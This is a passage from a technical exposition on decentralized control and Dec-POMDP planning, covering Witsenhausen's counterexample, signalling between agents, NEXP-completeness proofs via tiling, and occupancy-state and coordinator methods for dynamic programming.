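$$x_1=x_0+u_1,\qquad y=x_1+v,\qquad x_2=x_1-u_2$$

The team wants to minimise the expected cost

$$J=\mathbb E\big[k^2u_1^2+x_2^2\big]$$

The first agent is well informed, but its actions add to the cost at a rate set by $k$. The second agent's actions add nothing to the cost, but it cannot see exactly what it has to cancel. The information structure is non-classical because the second agent sees $y$ but not $x_0$. If the second agent also knew $x_0$, the first could do nothing, the second could subtract $x_0$, and the cost would be zero.

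Researchers usually test the problem at $k=0.2$ and $\sigma=5$. If the first agent does nothing, the second can only estimate $x_0$ from $y$, and the cost is $25/26\approx0.962$. If the first agent cancels $x_0$ completely, the cost is $0.04\times25=1$. Between these lie the linear policies, in which the first agent scales the number to $x_1=\lambda x_0$. The second agent's best reply is then also linear, and the cost is

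$$k^2\sigma^2(1-\lambda)^2+\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{1+\lambda^2\sigma^2}$$

The minimum is 0.96, barely better than doing nothing. The first agent can attain it with $\lambda$ at about 0.958, which leaves the number almost unchanged, or at about 0.042, which cancels nearly all of it.

In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first agent looks only at the sign of $x_0$ and moves the number to $+5$ or $-5$. These two values are ten standard deviations of the noise apart, so the second agent can almost always tell which one it faces and cancel it nearly perfectly. Almost all of the remaining cost comes from the first agent's moves. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, recomputed the total as 0.404, less than half the cost of the best linear policy.

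A linear policy cannot do this because it leaves $x_1$ normally distributed, with no gaps between its possible values. The noise then hides small differences in $x_1$, whatever its value. Moving the number to separate levels creates gaps that the noise rarely crosses.

More levels work better still, because the nearest one is then usually closer. Telsang and colleagues used seven levels, at 0, ±6.15, ±12.8 and ±19.8, and estimated the cost at 0.1712 from 600,000 random samples. With slightly different levels taken from an earlier search, they estimated it at 0.16. Moving $x_0$ to the nearest of several levels about 6.5 apart gives the first agent a cost of roughly $0.04\times6.5^2/12\approx0.14$, so most of the team's cost still comes from making the number easy for the second agent to read. In the earlier search, slightly sloping steps had a lower cost than flat ones.

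### What is known about the optimum

Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of policies exists. He also proved that, for any policy of the first agent, the second agent's best reply is the expected value of $x_1$ given $y$. This leaves only one function to find, the first agent's policy.

Even so, the search is hard. *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) attributes this to the information structure, which makes the problem non-convex, so the average of two good policies can be worse than either. For example, averaging the two best linear policies gives $\lambda=0.5$, which raises the cost from 0.96 to 1.11 even with the second agent's best reply.

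Improving one agent's policy at a time can also stop short of the best joint policy. If the second agent uses a linear policy, the first agent's cost is quadratic in $u_1$, so its best reply is linear too. Each of the two best linear pairs is therefore person-by-person optimal at a cost of 0.96, although changing both policies together can reduce the cost to about 0.17.

For many years the firmest results were bounds. One concerned a version of Witsenhausen's counterexample in which the agents handle long lists of numbers instead of single numbers. As the lists grow, policies that round to fixed levels stay within a constant factor of the optimal cost, whatever the parameter values. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) built on this work and derived a lower bound on the optimal cost for lists of finite length.

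In October 2026, Lu and Li proved exactly when linear policies are optimal. If $\sigma\le\tfrac12$, they are optimal for every $k>0$. If $\sigma$ is larger, they are optimal only when $k$ is at least

$$k_c(\sigma)=(2-q)\sqrt{1-q^2},\quad\text{where } 0<q<1 \text{ and } \sigma^2q(2-q)(1+q)^2=1$$

For $\sigma=5$, the threshold is about 1.98, so the usual test case with $k=0.2$ is well inside the non-linear region. As $\sigma$ grows, the threshold approaches 2.

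This result contradicts a numerical finding by Telsang and colleagues. At $k=1$ and $\sigma=1$, they computed a cost of 0.4185, the same as for the best linear policy to six decimal places, and took linear policies to be optimal there. But the threshold on $k$ for $\sigma=1$ is about 1.57, so the true optimum is non-linear. Lu and Li's own numerical searches also missed better policies, finding them at only 39 of the 106 parameter pairs they tried below the boundary. They suggest that the gains at the other pairs may come from extreme values of $x_0$, which are so rare that a numerical search can miss them.

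They also proved that below the boundary no optimal policy for the first agent has a simple formula. The ratio $x_1/x_0$ does not approach a limit as $x_0$ grows, so an optimal policy cannot be assembled from finitely many pieces of polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. In particular, it cannot have a finite number of steps. Simple policies may still come very close to the exact optimum. The exact minimum cost at $k=0.2$ and $\sigma=5$ remains unknown. Lu and Li's best policy for these values has a cost of 0.1736, which is higher than that of the seven-level policies.

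### Actions that inform

The first agent's move in Witsenhausen's problem changes both the number that the team has to cancel and how much the second agent can learn from $y$. Control theorists call the deliberate use of the second effect *signalling*. Any action in a Dec-POMDP can serve as a signal if it influences what another agent will observe, even when the model contains no messages.

Oliehoek and Amato give the example of one agent that can mark a blackboard and another that can see the mark. In the model, marking is an action like any other, and the mark has no built-in meaning. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in room A or room B, and only the first agent knows which. Marking the board reduces the team's reward by 0.2. The second agent then enters one room, and the team receives a reward of 1 if the parcel is there. Without a signal, the team averages 0.5. Now suppose the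 first agent marks the board only when the parcel is in A, and the second goes to A if it sees a mark and to B otherwise. The second agent learns as much from a blank board as from a mark, so it always finds the parcel. The team incurs the penalty only half the time and averages $1-0.5\times0.2=0.9$.

The agents have to adopt such a code together. The first agent gains nothing by marking the board if the second always enters room A, and the second gains nothing by looking if the first never marks it. "Never mark, always enter A" is therefore person-by-person optimal, with a value of 0.5. Sinha and colleagues therefore count signalling, along with the immediate reward, among the things that agents in a Dec-POMDP must coordinate.

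A non-classical information structure does not always make signalling worthwhile. Lu and Li cite two results on linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Ho and Chu showed that linear policies remain optimal if every agent whose observations depend on another's action also knows what that other agent knew when it acted. The second agent would then learn nothing new from a signal. Bansal and Başar showed that, in a family of problems like Witsenhausen's, linear policies are also optimal if the cost contains no product of the two agents' decisions. Witsenhausen's cost contains the term $-2u_1u_2$, which comes from expanding $(x_0+u_1-u_2)^2$.

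A single agent in a POMDP also acts to gain information, as when it listens for the tiger, but it can assess listening from its current belief alone because it knows what it has done and how reliable the sound is. The value of a signal to another agent also depends on what the sender would have done in other circumstances. Marking the board when the parcel is in A is useful only if the first agent leaves it blank when the parcel is in B. If it marks the board in both cases, the mark reduces the reward just as much, but the second agent learns nothing from it. A planner therefore has to choose an agent's actions for all its possible local histories together, whereas the Bellman equation for a POMDP lets it choose the best action for each belief separately.

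## How much harder planning becomes

A finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has finitely many deterministic joint policies, and at least one of them is optimal. A planner could therefore evaluate them all and keep the best, but this soon becomes impractical, as Dec-Tiger shows.

### Counting joint policies

After $t$ steps, an agent in Dec-Tiger has heard one of $2^t$ possible sequences of sounds. A deterministic local policy for a horizon of $h$ steps assigns one of three actions to each of the $1+2+\dots+2^{h-1}=2^h-1$ possible sequences. Each agent therefore has $3^{2^h-1}$ local policies, and the number of joint policies is the square of that.

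| Horizon | Sequences per agent | Local policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | $2.06\times10^{14}$ |
| 5 | 31 | $6.18\times10^{14}$ | $3.82\times10^{29}$ |
| 6 | 63 | $1.14\times10^{30}$ | $1.31\times10^{60}$ |

A computer that evaluates a million joint policies per second needs five seconds at horizon 3, six and a half years at horizon 4 and about $10^{16}$ years at horizon 5. For $n$ agents with $|A|$ actions and $|\Omega|$ observations each, the number of joint policies is

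$$|A|^{\,n\,(|\Omega|^h-1)/(|\Omega|-1)}$$

The number of joint policies is doubly exponential in the horizon $h$. Oliehoek and Amato calculate this number for several benchmarks. In one, two robots push boxes, each with four actions and five observations, and at horizon 6 they have about $10^{4703}$ joint policies. Evaluating a single joint policy is also slow, because the number of joint observation sequences grows as $|\Omega|^{nh}$.

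These counts do not by themselves prove that planning is hard. Suppose one controller heard both agents' sounds in Dec-Tiger and chose both actions. At horizon 3 it would choose among nine joint actions for each of 21 sequences of joint observations, which gives $9^{21}\approx1.1\times10^{20}$ policies, far more than the 4.8 million joint policies of the separate agents. Its problem is still easier, because it is a POMDP and the controller can work backwards, choosing the best joint action after each history separately. There are 1,333 histories of joint actions and observations, so comparing nine joint actions after each takes about 12,000 evaluations. Separate agents cannot use this shortcut, and the counts do not show whether a cleverer one exists for them.

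### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions, so the planning problem is to decide whether any joint policy for a given model has a value of at least a given number $K$. Computing the optimal value is at least as hard, because comparing that value with $K$ answers the question. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as the square or the cube.

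| Class | Questions in the class | Planning problem complete for it |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can find the answer in polynomial time | MDP |
| NP | Every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time | Two agents that decide once |
| PSPACE | A computer can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | POMDP |
| EXP | A computer can find the answer in exponential time | |
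| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time | Dec-MDP and Dec-POMDP |

Each class contains the ones above it. A problem is *hard* for a class if every question in the class translates efficiently into a case of that problem, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Theorists have proved that P differs from EXP, and therefore from NEXP. Most also expect P to differ from NP and PSPACE, and EXP to differ from NEXP, but nobody has proved any of these.

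The entries for the MDP and the POMDP come from a 1987 paper by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. Like the last row, they assume that the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Solving a POMDP takes little memory because a planner can explore the tree of histories one branch at a time. It computes the value of a history from the values of its continuations, keeps the best action's value and reuses the memory for the next branch. The search may take exponential time, but the planner stores only one branch and a few running totals at a time.

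### One decision each is already hard

The earliest hardness result for separate agents is for a problem with no time steps, which Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* (1982). Two agents each receive a private observation and make one decision without communicating. A table lists the acceptable pairs of decisions for every pair of observations. The problem is to determine whether the agents can fix local policies in advance that always produce an acceptable pair.

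If both agents choose between two options, a computer can solve the problem in linear time. A statement such as "Agent 1 chooses option A when it sees observation 5" is either true or false, and each unacceptable pair of choices becomes a rule linking two such statements. These rules are easy to solve because settling one statement forces others in a chain. If one of the agents has three options, the rules can express conditions on three statements at once, and the problem becomes NP-complete. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) showed in *Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* that with three agents, the problem is NP-complete even if each has only two options.

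A single step of a Dec-POMDP can contain this problem, so planning for a Dec-POMDP is at least NP-hard. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) observed this in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* and also proved that a version of Witsenhausen's counterexample with whole numbers in place of real ones is NP-complete. Their proof builds special probability distributions for the starting number and the noise, so it does not cover the original problem, where both are normally distributed.

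NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P differs from NP. Planning over several steps is also harder than NP-hardness alone implies. When agents decide once, a local policy lists one decision per observation, so it is no longer than the input, and a computer can check it quickly. Over several steps, a local policy needs an action for every sequence of observations, so the list becomes exponentially long.

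### Why exponential time is enough to check a policy

Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that the finite-horizon problem for two or more agents is NEXP-complete. Half of this result is that the problem is no harder than NEXP, because a joint policy can serve as the proof of a "yes" answer. If the horizon is shorter than the number of states, each agent has at most exponentially many observation sequences, so a table of all its actions is at most exponentially long. Since the tables fix every action, a computer can follow every joint observation sequence, compute its probability and reward, and compare the expected total with $K$ in exponential time.

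The restriction on the horizon matters because an input can specify a very long horizon in few digits. One million, for example, takes 20 binary digits. Policies for such horizons could be doubly exponential in the length of the input, too long to write down in exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues left the exact difficulty for arbitrary horizons open, citing *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000). The hardness half of the theorem holds even without the restriction, because a problem that is hard at short horizons stays hard when longer ones are allowed too.

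### Turning a tiling puzzle into a planning problem

The other half shows that every problem in NEXP translates into a Dec-POMDP. Translating one NEXP-complete problem is enough, and Bernstein and colleagues chose a tiling puzzle. The input gives the side $n$ of a square board, a set of tile types, and lists of which pairs may be placed side by side and which may be placed one above the other. Tile 0 must go in the corner square $(0,0)$. The problem is to decide whether the board can be filled under these rules.

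The puzzle is so hard because the input gives $n$ in binary. A side of 1,024 takes eleven binary digits to write, but the board has 1,048,576 squares. A row of tiles can represent a computer's memory at one moment, and the next row can represent it a moment later, so filling the board can amount to finding a valid computation of exponential length.

The planning problem works like an interrogation of two suspects in separate rooms. The process draws two squares at random and reveals the coordinates of one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its own square. The reward is −1 if the answers break a rule and 0 otherwise:

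- If the squares are the same, the tiles must be the same.
- If the squares are neighbours, the tiles must be a permitted pair.
- If the square is the corner, the tile must be tile 0.

The agents can achieve an expected reward of 0 exactly when the board has a valid tiling. If a valid tiling exists, they can agree on it in advance and always earn 0. Conversely, if a joint policy has an expected reward of 0, it must pass every test, whatever squares the process draws, because no reward is positive. Each agent knows only its own square, so its local policy is a complete tiling of the board. Passing the test for equal squares requires the two tilings to be identical, and passing the other tests requires the shared tiling to obey the rules.

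The translation must also be short. The model lists its states one by one, and there are too many pairs of squares ($n^4$) to give each pair its own state. The state therefore stores only how the two squares are related, and is updated as the bits arrive. To check whether one number is exactly one more than another, the model compares them from the lowest bit upwards. There must be zero or more places where the smaller number has 1 and the larger has 0, then one place where the smaller has 0 and the larger has 1, then only equal bits. The numbers 3 and 4, or 011 and 100, pass this test. The test needs only a handful of states, so the model stays small even though the board is huge.

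### Keeping the agents honest when nothing is hidden

In this construction, neither agent sees how the squares are related, so the agents' combined observations do not reveal the state, and the model is a Dec-POMDP but not a Dec-MDP. Bernstein and colleagues extended the result to Dec-MDPs with three or more agents by adding an agent that sees the whole state but has only one action. The combined observations then reveal the state, but the two agents that make the decisions gain nothing from what the third one sees. Adding such an agent to a POMDP yields a two-agent Dec-MDP, which shows only that the two-agent case is PSPACE-hard. Its exact complexity was still unknown in 2000.

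If the agents were shown how their squares are related before they answered, they could pass the test even when no valid tiling exists. For example, suppose there are two tile types, A and B, where A is tile 0. The only permitted horizontal pair is A followed by B, and vertical neighbours must match. No board wider than two squares has a valid tiling, because no tile may be placed to the right of B. The agents can still pass if the left agent says A and the right agent says B when one square is directly to the left of the other, and both say A in all other cases.

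In 2002, Bernstein and colleagues settled the two-agent case by revealing the relation only after the agents have named their tiles. The new process has five phases:

1. **Select.** For each agent, the process picks one bit position in the coordinates of its future square and fixes that bit's value. The state stores only these two bits, and each agent sees the one that belongs to its partner.
2. **Generate.** The process reveals to each agent the bits of its own square and, apart from the stored ones, forgets them.
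3. **Query.** Each agent names a tile, and the state stores it.
4. **Echo.** The agents repeat the bits of their squares one at a time. The process works out the relation from what they say, in view of both. An agent that gets its stored bit wrong costs the team 1.
5. **Test.** The process applies the tiling rules to the stored tiles and the relation.

The agents now jointly observe the whole state, and they have two new ways to cheat. First, they can lie in the echo phase, for instance by reporting squares so far apart that no rule applies. But an agent does not know which of its own bits the state has stored. On a board with a side of 1,024, it has 20 bits to repeat, so lying about one of them lowers the team's reward by 1 with probability 1/20. Second, its partner, which knows which bit is stored, could try to pass on a hint by misreporting its own square, which would change the relation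 that both agents see. But the partner would then be lying without any hint about its own stored bit. The first agent to lie therefore takes the risk, and any risk makes the expected reward negative.

The agents could also try to exploit the one bit each sees of its partner's square. If that bit differs from the agent's own bit in the same position, the agent knows that the squares are different. If it matches, the squares may be the same, in which case both agents must name the same tile. The partner doesn't know which bit the agent has seen, so its answer cannot depend on that. The agent's answer must therefore depend only on its own square too. The answers given when the bits match define a single tiling for both agents.

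The process can test every rule on that tiling because neighbouring squares always have at least one bit in common. Horizontal neighbours, for example, have the same row number. With some probability, the stored bits are ones that the two squares share, and then both agents must answer from the common tiling. If the tiling breaks a rule anywhere, the expected reward is below 0.

The whole process takes $4\log_2 n+4$ steps, or 44 for the board with a million squares. Planning for two agents that jointly see the entire state is therefore as hard, in the worst case, as planning for any Dec-POMDP with a similarly limited horizon.

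### What the theorem rules out

No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every finite-horizon Dec-MDP or Dec-POMDP with two agents. This is proven outright, because P is known to differ from NEXP. By contrast, no one has ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm for finite-horizon POMDPs, though such an algorithm would imply that P equals PSPACE.

If EXP differs from NEXP, as most theorists expect, there is no exponential-time algorithm either. It doesn't follow that the worst case takes doubly exponential time, as listing every joint policy does, because some running times lie between exponential and doubly exponential. Oliehoek and Amato draw that conclusion, but Bernstein and colleagues more cautiously called doubly exponential time "most likely".

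The theorem also limits how efficiently the problem can be converted into a single-agent one. According to Garrido-Merchán, a polynomial-time conversion into a POMDP of polynomial size could exist only if PSPACE, EXP and NEXP were all the same class. Exact conversions are still possible, but unless the classes are the same, they must produce very large problems or take a long time.

### Settling for a nearly optimal policy

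The tiling proof does not show that near-optimal joint policies are hard to find. Suppose a tiling breaks only one rule, at one pair of neighbouring squares. In the 2000 construction, the agents lose only if the process draws that pair, which happens with probability $1/n^4$, where $n$ is the side length. For $n = 1{,}024$, the expected reward is about $-10^{-12}$, so a planner accurate to one part in a million could not distinguish this tiling from a valid one.

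In *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003) used a different method, based on multi-prover interactive protocols. In these protocols, a verifier with limited computing power queries several provers that cannot communicate with one another, much as the process queries the agents in the tiling proof. Babai, Fortnow and Lund had shown in 1991 that such protocols can verify exactly the problems in NEXP. Rabinovich et al. represented multi-agent systems as protocols of this kind and found complexity bounds that also hold for approximate solutions. As Oliehoek and Amato state the result, finding a joint policy whose value is within a given $\varepsilon$ of the optimum is also NEXP-complete.

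This rules out a polynomial-time method that guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every Dec-POMDP, but not methods that often come close without a guarantee. The guarantee is also only useful if $\varepsilon$ is small relative to the rewards. In three-step Dec-Tiger, every joint policy has a value between −303 and 60, so any policy would meet an error bound of 363.

### When the process never ends

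With an infinite horizon, the exact problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can determine in every case whether some joint policy reaches the value $K$. This is true even with one agent. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that infinite-horizon POMDPs, which are Dec-POMDPs with one agent, are undecidable under several measures of total reward. Infinite-horizon Dec-MDPs are undecidable too, since adding an idle agent that sees the state turns a POMDP into a Dec-MDP.

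Discounting makes approximation possible, because a planner can solve the problem for a finite number of steps and ignore the rest. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) describes an algorithm that gets within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in finite time and memory. Garrido-Merchán notes that without discounting, even approximation is undecidable for a single agent that maximises its average reward per step.

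Planning that finishes in finite time can still take too long to be practical. Dec-Tiger with $\gamma=0.9$ and a permitted error of 1 is an example. After $k$ steps, the agents can listen forever and earn −2 per step, while no policy can earn more than 20 per step. Planning for only $k$ steps therefore loses at most $0.9^k\times22/(1-0.9)=220\times0.9^k$, which falls below 1 at $k=52$. The number of joint policies for 52 steps has more than four quadrillion digits.

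### Do the hard cases matter in practice?

A common objection is that worst-case theorems reveal little about the problems people want to solve, and this is true of any single problem. NEXP-completeness describes how running time must grow over an infinite family of problems, so it can't be used to predict how hard Dec-Tiger with four steps is. POMDPs are also hard in the worst case, yet people still plan with them. Planners can skip most joint policies, and exact search methods have solved Dec-Tiger at horizons where listing every policy would be hopeless.

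The reply is less convincing as a reason to expect ordinary problems to be easy. The tiling problems have only two agents, a short horizon and exact observations. They are hard because each agent knows something its partner does not, yet their actions have to fit together in every combination of circumstances. Much ordinary teamwork is like this. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that such problems are NP-complete even when each agent makes only one decision.

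Restricting the problem in natural ways does not necessarily make planning easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) proves that Dec-MDPs remain NEXP-complete when the agents' task is to reach a goal state. Some restrictions do lower the complexity, mainly ones that keep the agents' transitions and observations independent. But Allen and Zilberstein (2009), in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, found that relaxing such assumptions even slightly brings back the full difficulty of the general case, so a planner cannot count on an efficient exact solution even when the agents are almost independent.

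An approximate solution may still be good enough in such a case. Suppose a problem would be easy without a link between the agents that changes the reward by at most $\delta$ at each step. If a planner ignores the link, its estimate of any joint policy's value over $h$ steps is off by at most $h\delta$, so the policy it chooses is at most $2h\delta$ worse than the best one. With ten steps and $\delta=0.01$, the loss is at most 0.2. The same argument gives no useful bound for Dec-Tiger, where the team's reward when one agent opens the correct door is 9 if the other agent listens and −100 if the other agent opens the wrong door.

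## Restoring dynamic programming with a planner that chooses decision rules

In a Dec-POMDP, an agent's beliefs about its partners should depend on their policies, but good policies depend on those beliefs. A planner that computes every local policy in advance can avoid this circular dependence because it chooses the policies itself. Its "action" at each time step is a complete set of decision rules, one per agent. The team's problem then has a single decision maker again, and the Bellman equation applies.

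*Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) lists the conditions a summary of the past must meet to serve as the state in dynamic programming. The decision maker must be able to compute the summary from what it knows. The summary and the next action must also determine the probabilities of the immediate reward and of the next summary. Under these conditions, the expected future reward doesn't depend on the policy that led to the present summary, so the planner can look for the best action at each summary separately. A belief state meets these conditions in a POMDP, but one agent's belief in a Dec-POMDP does not.

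### A designer who sees nothing

The oldest version of the idea is the designer's approach, which Sinha and colleagues trace to Witsenhausen's 1973 paper and to later work by Mahajan. An imaginary designer knows the model but observes nothing while the process runs, so it can write down its whole plan before the start. The plan is a fixed list of decision rules, one for each agent at each step, and the agents apply these rules to their own histories.

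The designer doesn't know the state or what the agents have seen, but it can compute the probability of each combination. The course notes *Designer’s Approach* therefore treat the designer's task as equivalent to a POMDP, with a belief that covers both the environment and the agents' memories. The designer receives no observations, so its earlier choices completely determine this belief.

Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2016), in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, built a model of this kind for agents that remember everything. Its state is the *occupancy state* $\xi_t$, the joint distribution over the state and all agents' local histories after $t$ steps. Write $\boldsymbol\theta=(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)$ for a joint history and $\mathbf d_t=(d_{1,t},\dots,d_{n,t})$ for the decision rules at step $t$. Agents with histories $\boldsymbol\theta$ take the joint action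 $\mathbf d_t(\boldsymbol\theta)=(d_{1,t}(\theta_1),\dots,d_{n,t}(\theta_n))$. The next occupancy state is

$$\xi_{t+1}\big(s',(\boldsymbol\theta,\mathbf a,\mathbf o)\big)=\sum_{s}\xi_t(s,\boldsymbol\theta)\,T(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,O(\mathbf o\mid\mathbf a,s'),\qquad \mathbf a=\mathbf d_t(\boldsymbol\theta)$$

and the expected reward is an average over the entries of the present one:

$$\bar R(\xi_t,\mathbf d_t)=\sum_{s,\boldsymbol\theta}\xi_t(s,\boldsymbol\theta)\,R\big(s,\mathbf d_t(\boldsymbol\theta)\big)$$

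Write $F(\xi_t,\mathbf d_t)$ for the next occupancy state. The Bellman equation is then

$$V^*_t(\xi_t)=\max_{\mathbf d_t}\Big[\bar R(\xi_t,\mathbf d_t)+V^*_{t+1}\big(F(\xi_t,\mathbf d_t)\big)\Big],\qquad V^*_h=0$$

The transition resembles the belief update in a POMDP, but without the normalizing division, because the planner has no observation to condition on. $\xi_t$ already includes all the process's randomness, so each choice of rules leads to exactly one next occupancy state, and the Bellman equation does not average over possible next states.

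The conversion is exact because a list of decision rules is a joint policy and has the same value in both models. The best list is therefore an optimal joint policy. Separate agents can carry it out because each rule $d_{i,t}$ takes only agent $i$'s own history as input.

The drawback is that each of the planner's actions is now a function. In Witsenhausen's counterexample, the planner's first action is the whole function from $x_0$ to $u_1$, and the optimal choice of even this one function is still unknown.

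### One step in Dec-Tiger

Suppose both agents in Dec-Tiger listen at the first step. The occupancy state then has eight entries, one for each combination of the tiger's position and the sound each agent hears. The table lists these entries and the team's reward if each agent next opens the door opposite the sound it heard.

| Agent 1 heard | Agent 2 heard | Tiger left: probability, reward | Tiger right: probability, reward |
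|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.36125, +20 | 0.01125, −50 |
| Left | Right | 0.06375, −100 | 0.06375, −100 |
| Right | Left | 0.06375, −100 | 0.06375, −100 |
| Right | Right | 0.01125, −50 | 0.36125, +20 |

The entry 0.36125 is $0.5\times0.85\times0.85$. Multiplying each reward by its probability and adding the results gives

$$0.7225\times20-0.255\times100-0.0225\times50=-12.175$$

Each agent picks the safe door 85% of the time, but they open different doors in about a quarter of cases, and the penalty of 100 for doing so outweighs their winnings.

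Two separate beliefs could not replace this table. Each agent hears a sound from the left with probability 0.5, so if the sounds were independent, both would come from the left with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.3725, because both agents listen to the same tiger. Garrido-Merchán makes the general point that the occupancy state cannot validly be split into one belief per agent.

If this is the last step, the best pair of rules has both agents listen whatever they heard, which gives −2. Now suppose two steps remain. Opening the doors resets the problem, so the agents' best choice at the last step is to listen, and the total is $-12.175-2=-14.175$.

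Listening instead leads to an occupancy state with 32 entries, since each agent has heard one of four sequences. The planner can then tell each agent to open the door opposite the sounds it heard if the two sounds match, and to listen otherwise. Both agents then open the safe door with probability 0.52, and the expected reward over all 32 entries is 9.19. Listening now is therefore worth $-2+9.19=7.19$. With the first step included, the team earns an expected 5.19 over three steps, the most any joint policy can achieve.

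Because the planner selects both agents' rules together, it never needs to compute what either agent believes about the other.

### Using what all the agents know

The designer ignores everything that happens at run time, which wastes information if the agents learn some things in common, such as one another's past actions. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) replaces the designer with a coordinator that sees the common information but none of the agents' private information. At each step the coordinator issues prescriptions, the paper's term for decision rules that map private information to actions.

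Their smallest example has two agents that each decide once. Both see a common signal, each also sees a private signal, and all signals and actions have two possible values. An agent's policy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of signals it can see, so each agent has $2^4=16$ policies and the team has 256 joint policies. The coordinator can treat the two values of the common signal separately, comparing $4\times4=16$ pairs of prescriptions for each value, for 32 evaluations in all.

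The team doesn't need a real coordinator. Every agent knows the common information and the coordinator's strategy, so it can work out the coordinator's prescriptions and apply its own to its private information. Conversely, any joint policy becomes a strategy for the coordinator once the common information is held fixed. Nayyar and colleagues prove that both translations preserve the expected total, so the two problems have the same optimum.

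The coordinator faces a POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the state $s$ and the agents' private information $\mathbf m=(m_1,\dots,m_n)$, and its observation $z$ is whatever the agents newly learn in common. Its belief $\beta(s,\mathbf m)$ is the distribution over the hidden state given the common information, and the value of a belief is

$$V_t(\beta)=\max_{\mathbf d}\Big[\sum_{s,\mathbf m}\beta(s,\mathbf m)\,R\big(s,\mathbf d(\mathbf m)\big)+\sum_z\Pr(z\mid\beta,\mathbf d)\,V_{t+1}(\beta_{\mathbf d,z})\Big]$$

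Here $\beta_{\mathbf d,z}$ is the belief that follows from $\beta$ after prescriptions $\mathbf d$ and observation $z$. This is the POMDP equation with prescriptions in place of actions.

Mahajan and Mannan describe a communication problem that shows what the coordinator does. Two devices share a radio channel, and each can store one packet. A transmission succeeds only if the channel is idle and the other device stays silent. Each device sees its own store, and both see afterwards who transmitted. Suppose the channel is certainly idle, a success earns 1, every attempt reduces the reward by 0.1, and the common information gives each device a probability of 0.2 of holding a packet. If the coordinator tells both devices to transmit if they hold a packet, the expected immediate reward is $2\times0.2\times0.8-0.1\times0.4=0.28$. If it lets only one of them transmit, the expected reward is $0.2\times0.9=0.18$.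 At a probability of 0.6, letting only one transmit is better, with an expected reward of 0.54 compared with 0.36 for both.

The prescriptions also determine what the devices can infer from silence. If a device had instructions to send any packet it held and it stayed silent, both devices know that its store was empty. The probability that it holds a packet at the next step is just the chance of a new arrival, say 0.1. If it had instructions to stay silent, its silence gives no information about its store, and the probability rises from 0.2 to $0.2+0.8\times0.1=0.28$.

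The coordinator's problem covers a range of models. If the agents share all their information, no private information remains, so the prescriptions are joint actions and the belief is the ordinary POMDP belief. If they share nothing, the coordinator sees nothing and becomes the designer. In intermediate cases, such as sharing with a delay, the coordinator sees part of the history. The functions it has to choose get smaller as the agents have more information in common.

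The method requires two conditions. First, the common information must only grow, because a coordinator that lost some of it could not update its belief correctly. Second, what an agent keeps in its private memory must not depend on the common information. Otherwise the hidden state would have to include the common information and would grow at every step.

To show that a belief is enough, Nayyar and colleagues had to let all the agents switch to it together. Improving one agent at a time could not have produced this result, because an agent may need the complete record of common information to predict a partner whose policy uses that record.

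In their extension to an endless, discounted process, some optimal strategy uses the same map from beliefs to prescriptions at every step when the private memories have a fixed size. But if the agents share nothing, the belief changes over time in a predetermined way, so the rule an agent follows may still differ from step to step.

### Why the value function is piecewise linear and convex

There are infinitely many occupancy states, so a planner cannot store a value for each. It can get round this in the same way as a POMDP planner. Fix the decision rules for all the remaining steps. Each state $s$ and joint history $\boldsymbol\theta$ then has a definite expected remaining reward $\alpha(s,\boldsymbol\theta)$, and the value of these rules at an occupancy state $\xi$ is

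$$\sum_{s,\boldsymbol\theta}\xi(s,\boldsymbol\theta)\,\alpha(s,\boldsymbol\theta)$$

This is linear in $\xi$. With one step remaining, the eight rewards in the Dec-Tiger table form such an $\alpha$. There are only finitely many deterministic continuations, and the optimal value is the value of the best one. $V^*_t$ is therefore the maximum of finitely many linear functions, so it is piecewise linear and convex.

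The simplest example is Dec-Tiger with one step left and no sounds heard yet. The occupancy state is the probability $p$ that the tiger is on the left. Listening is worth −2, opening the right-hand door together is worth $70p-50$, and opening the left-hand door together is worth $20-70p$. Every other joint action is worse than the best of these three for every $p$. The value function is the maximum of these three lines, so it is flat in the middle and rises towards both ends. The agents should open the right-hand door once $p$ exceeds about 0.69.

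The shape of $V^*_t$ lets a planner use results from some occupancy states to bound the value at others. The linear function of any continuation is a lower bound on $V^*_t$ everywhere, since the planner could always choose that continuation. Convexity also gives upper bounds, because the value at a point between two others is at most the corresponding weighted average of their values.

Dibangoye and colleagues use this property to bring POMDP algorithms to Dec-POMDPs. Their planner, feature-based heuristic search value iteration (FB-HSVI), adapts Smith and Simmons's 2004 method for POMDPs. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value function. Starting from the initial occupancy state, it repeatedly picks the decision rules that are best under the upper bound, which produces a sequence of occupancy states. It then works backward through the sequence, tightening both bounds at each state.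 When the gap between the bounds at the initial occupancy state falls below a chosen $\varepsilon$, the planner has a joint policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, without having had to examine regions that good policies do not reach.

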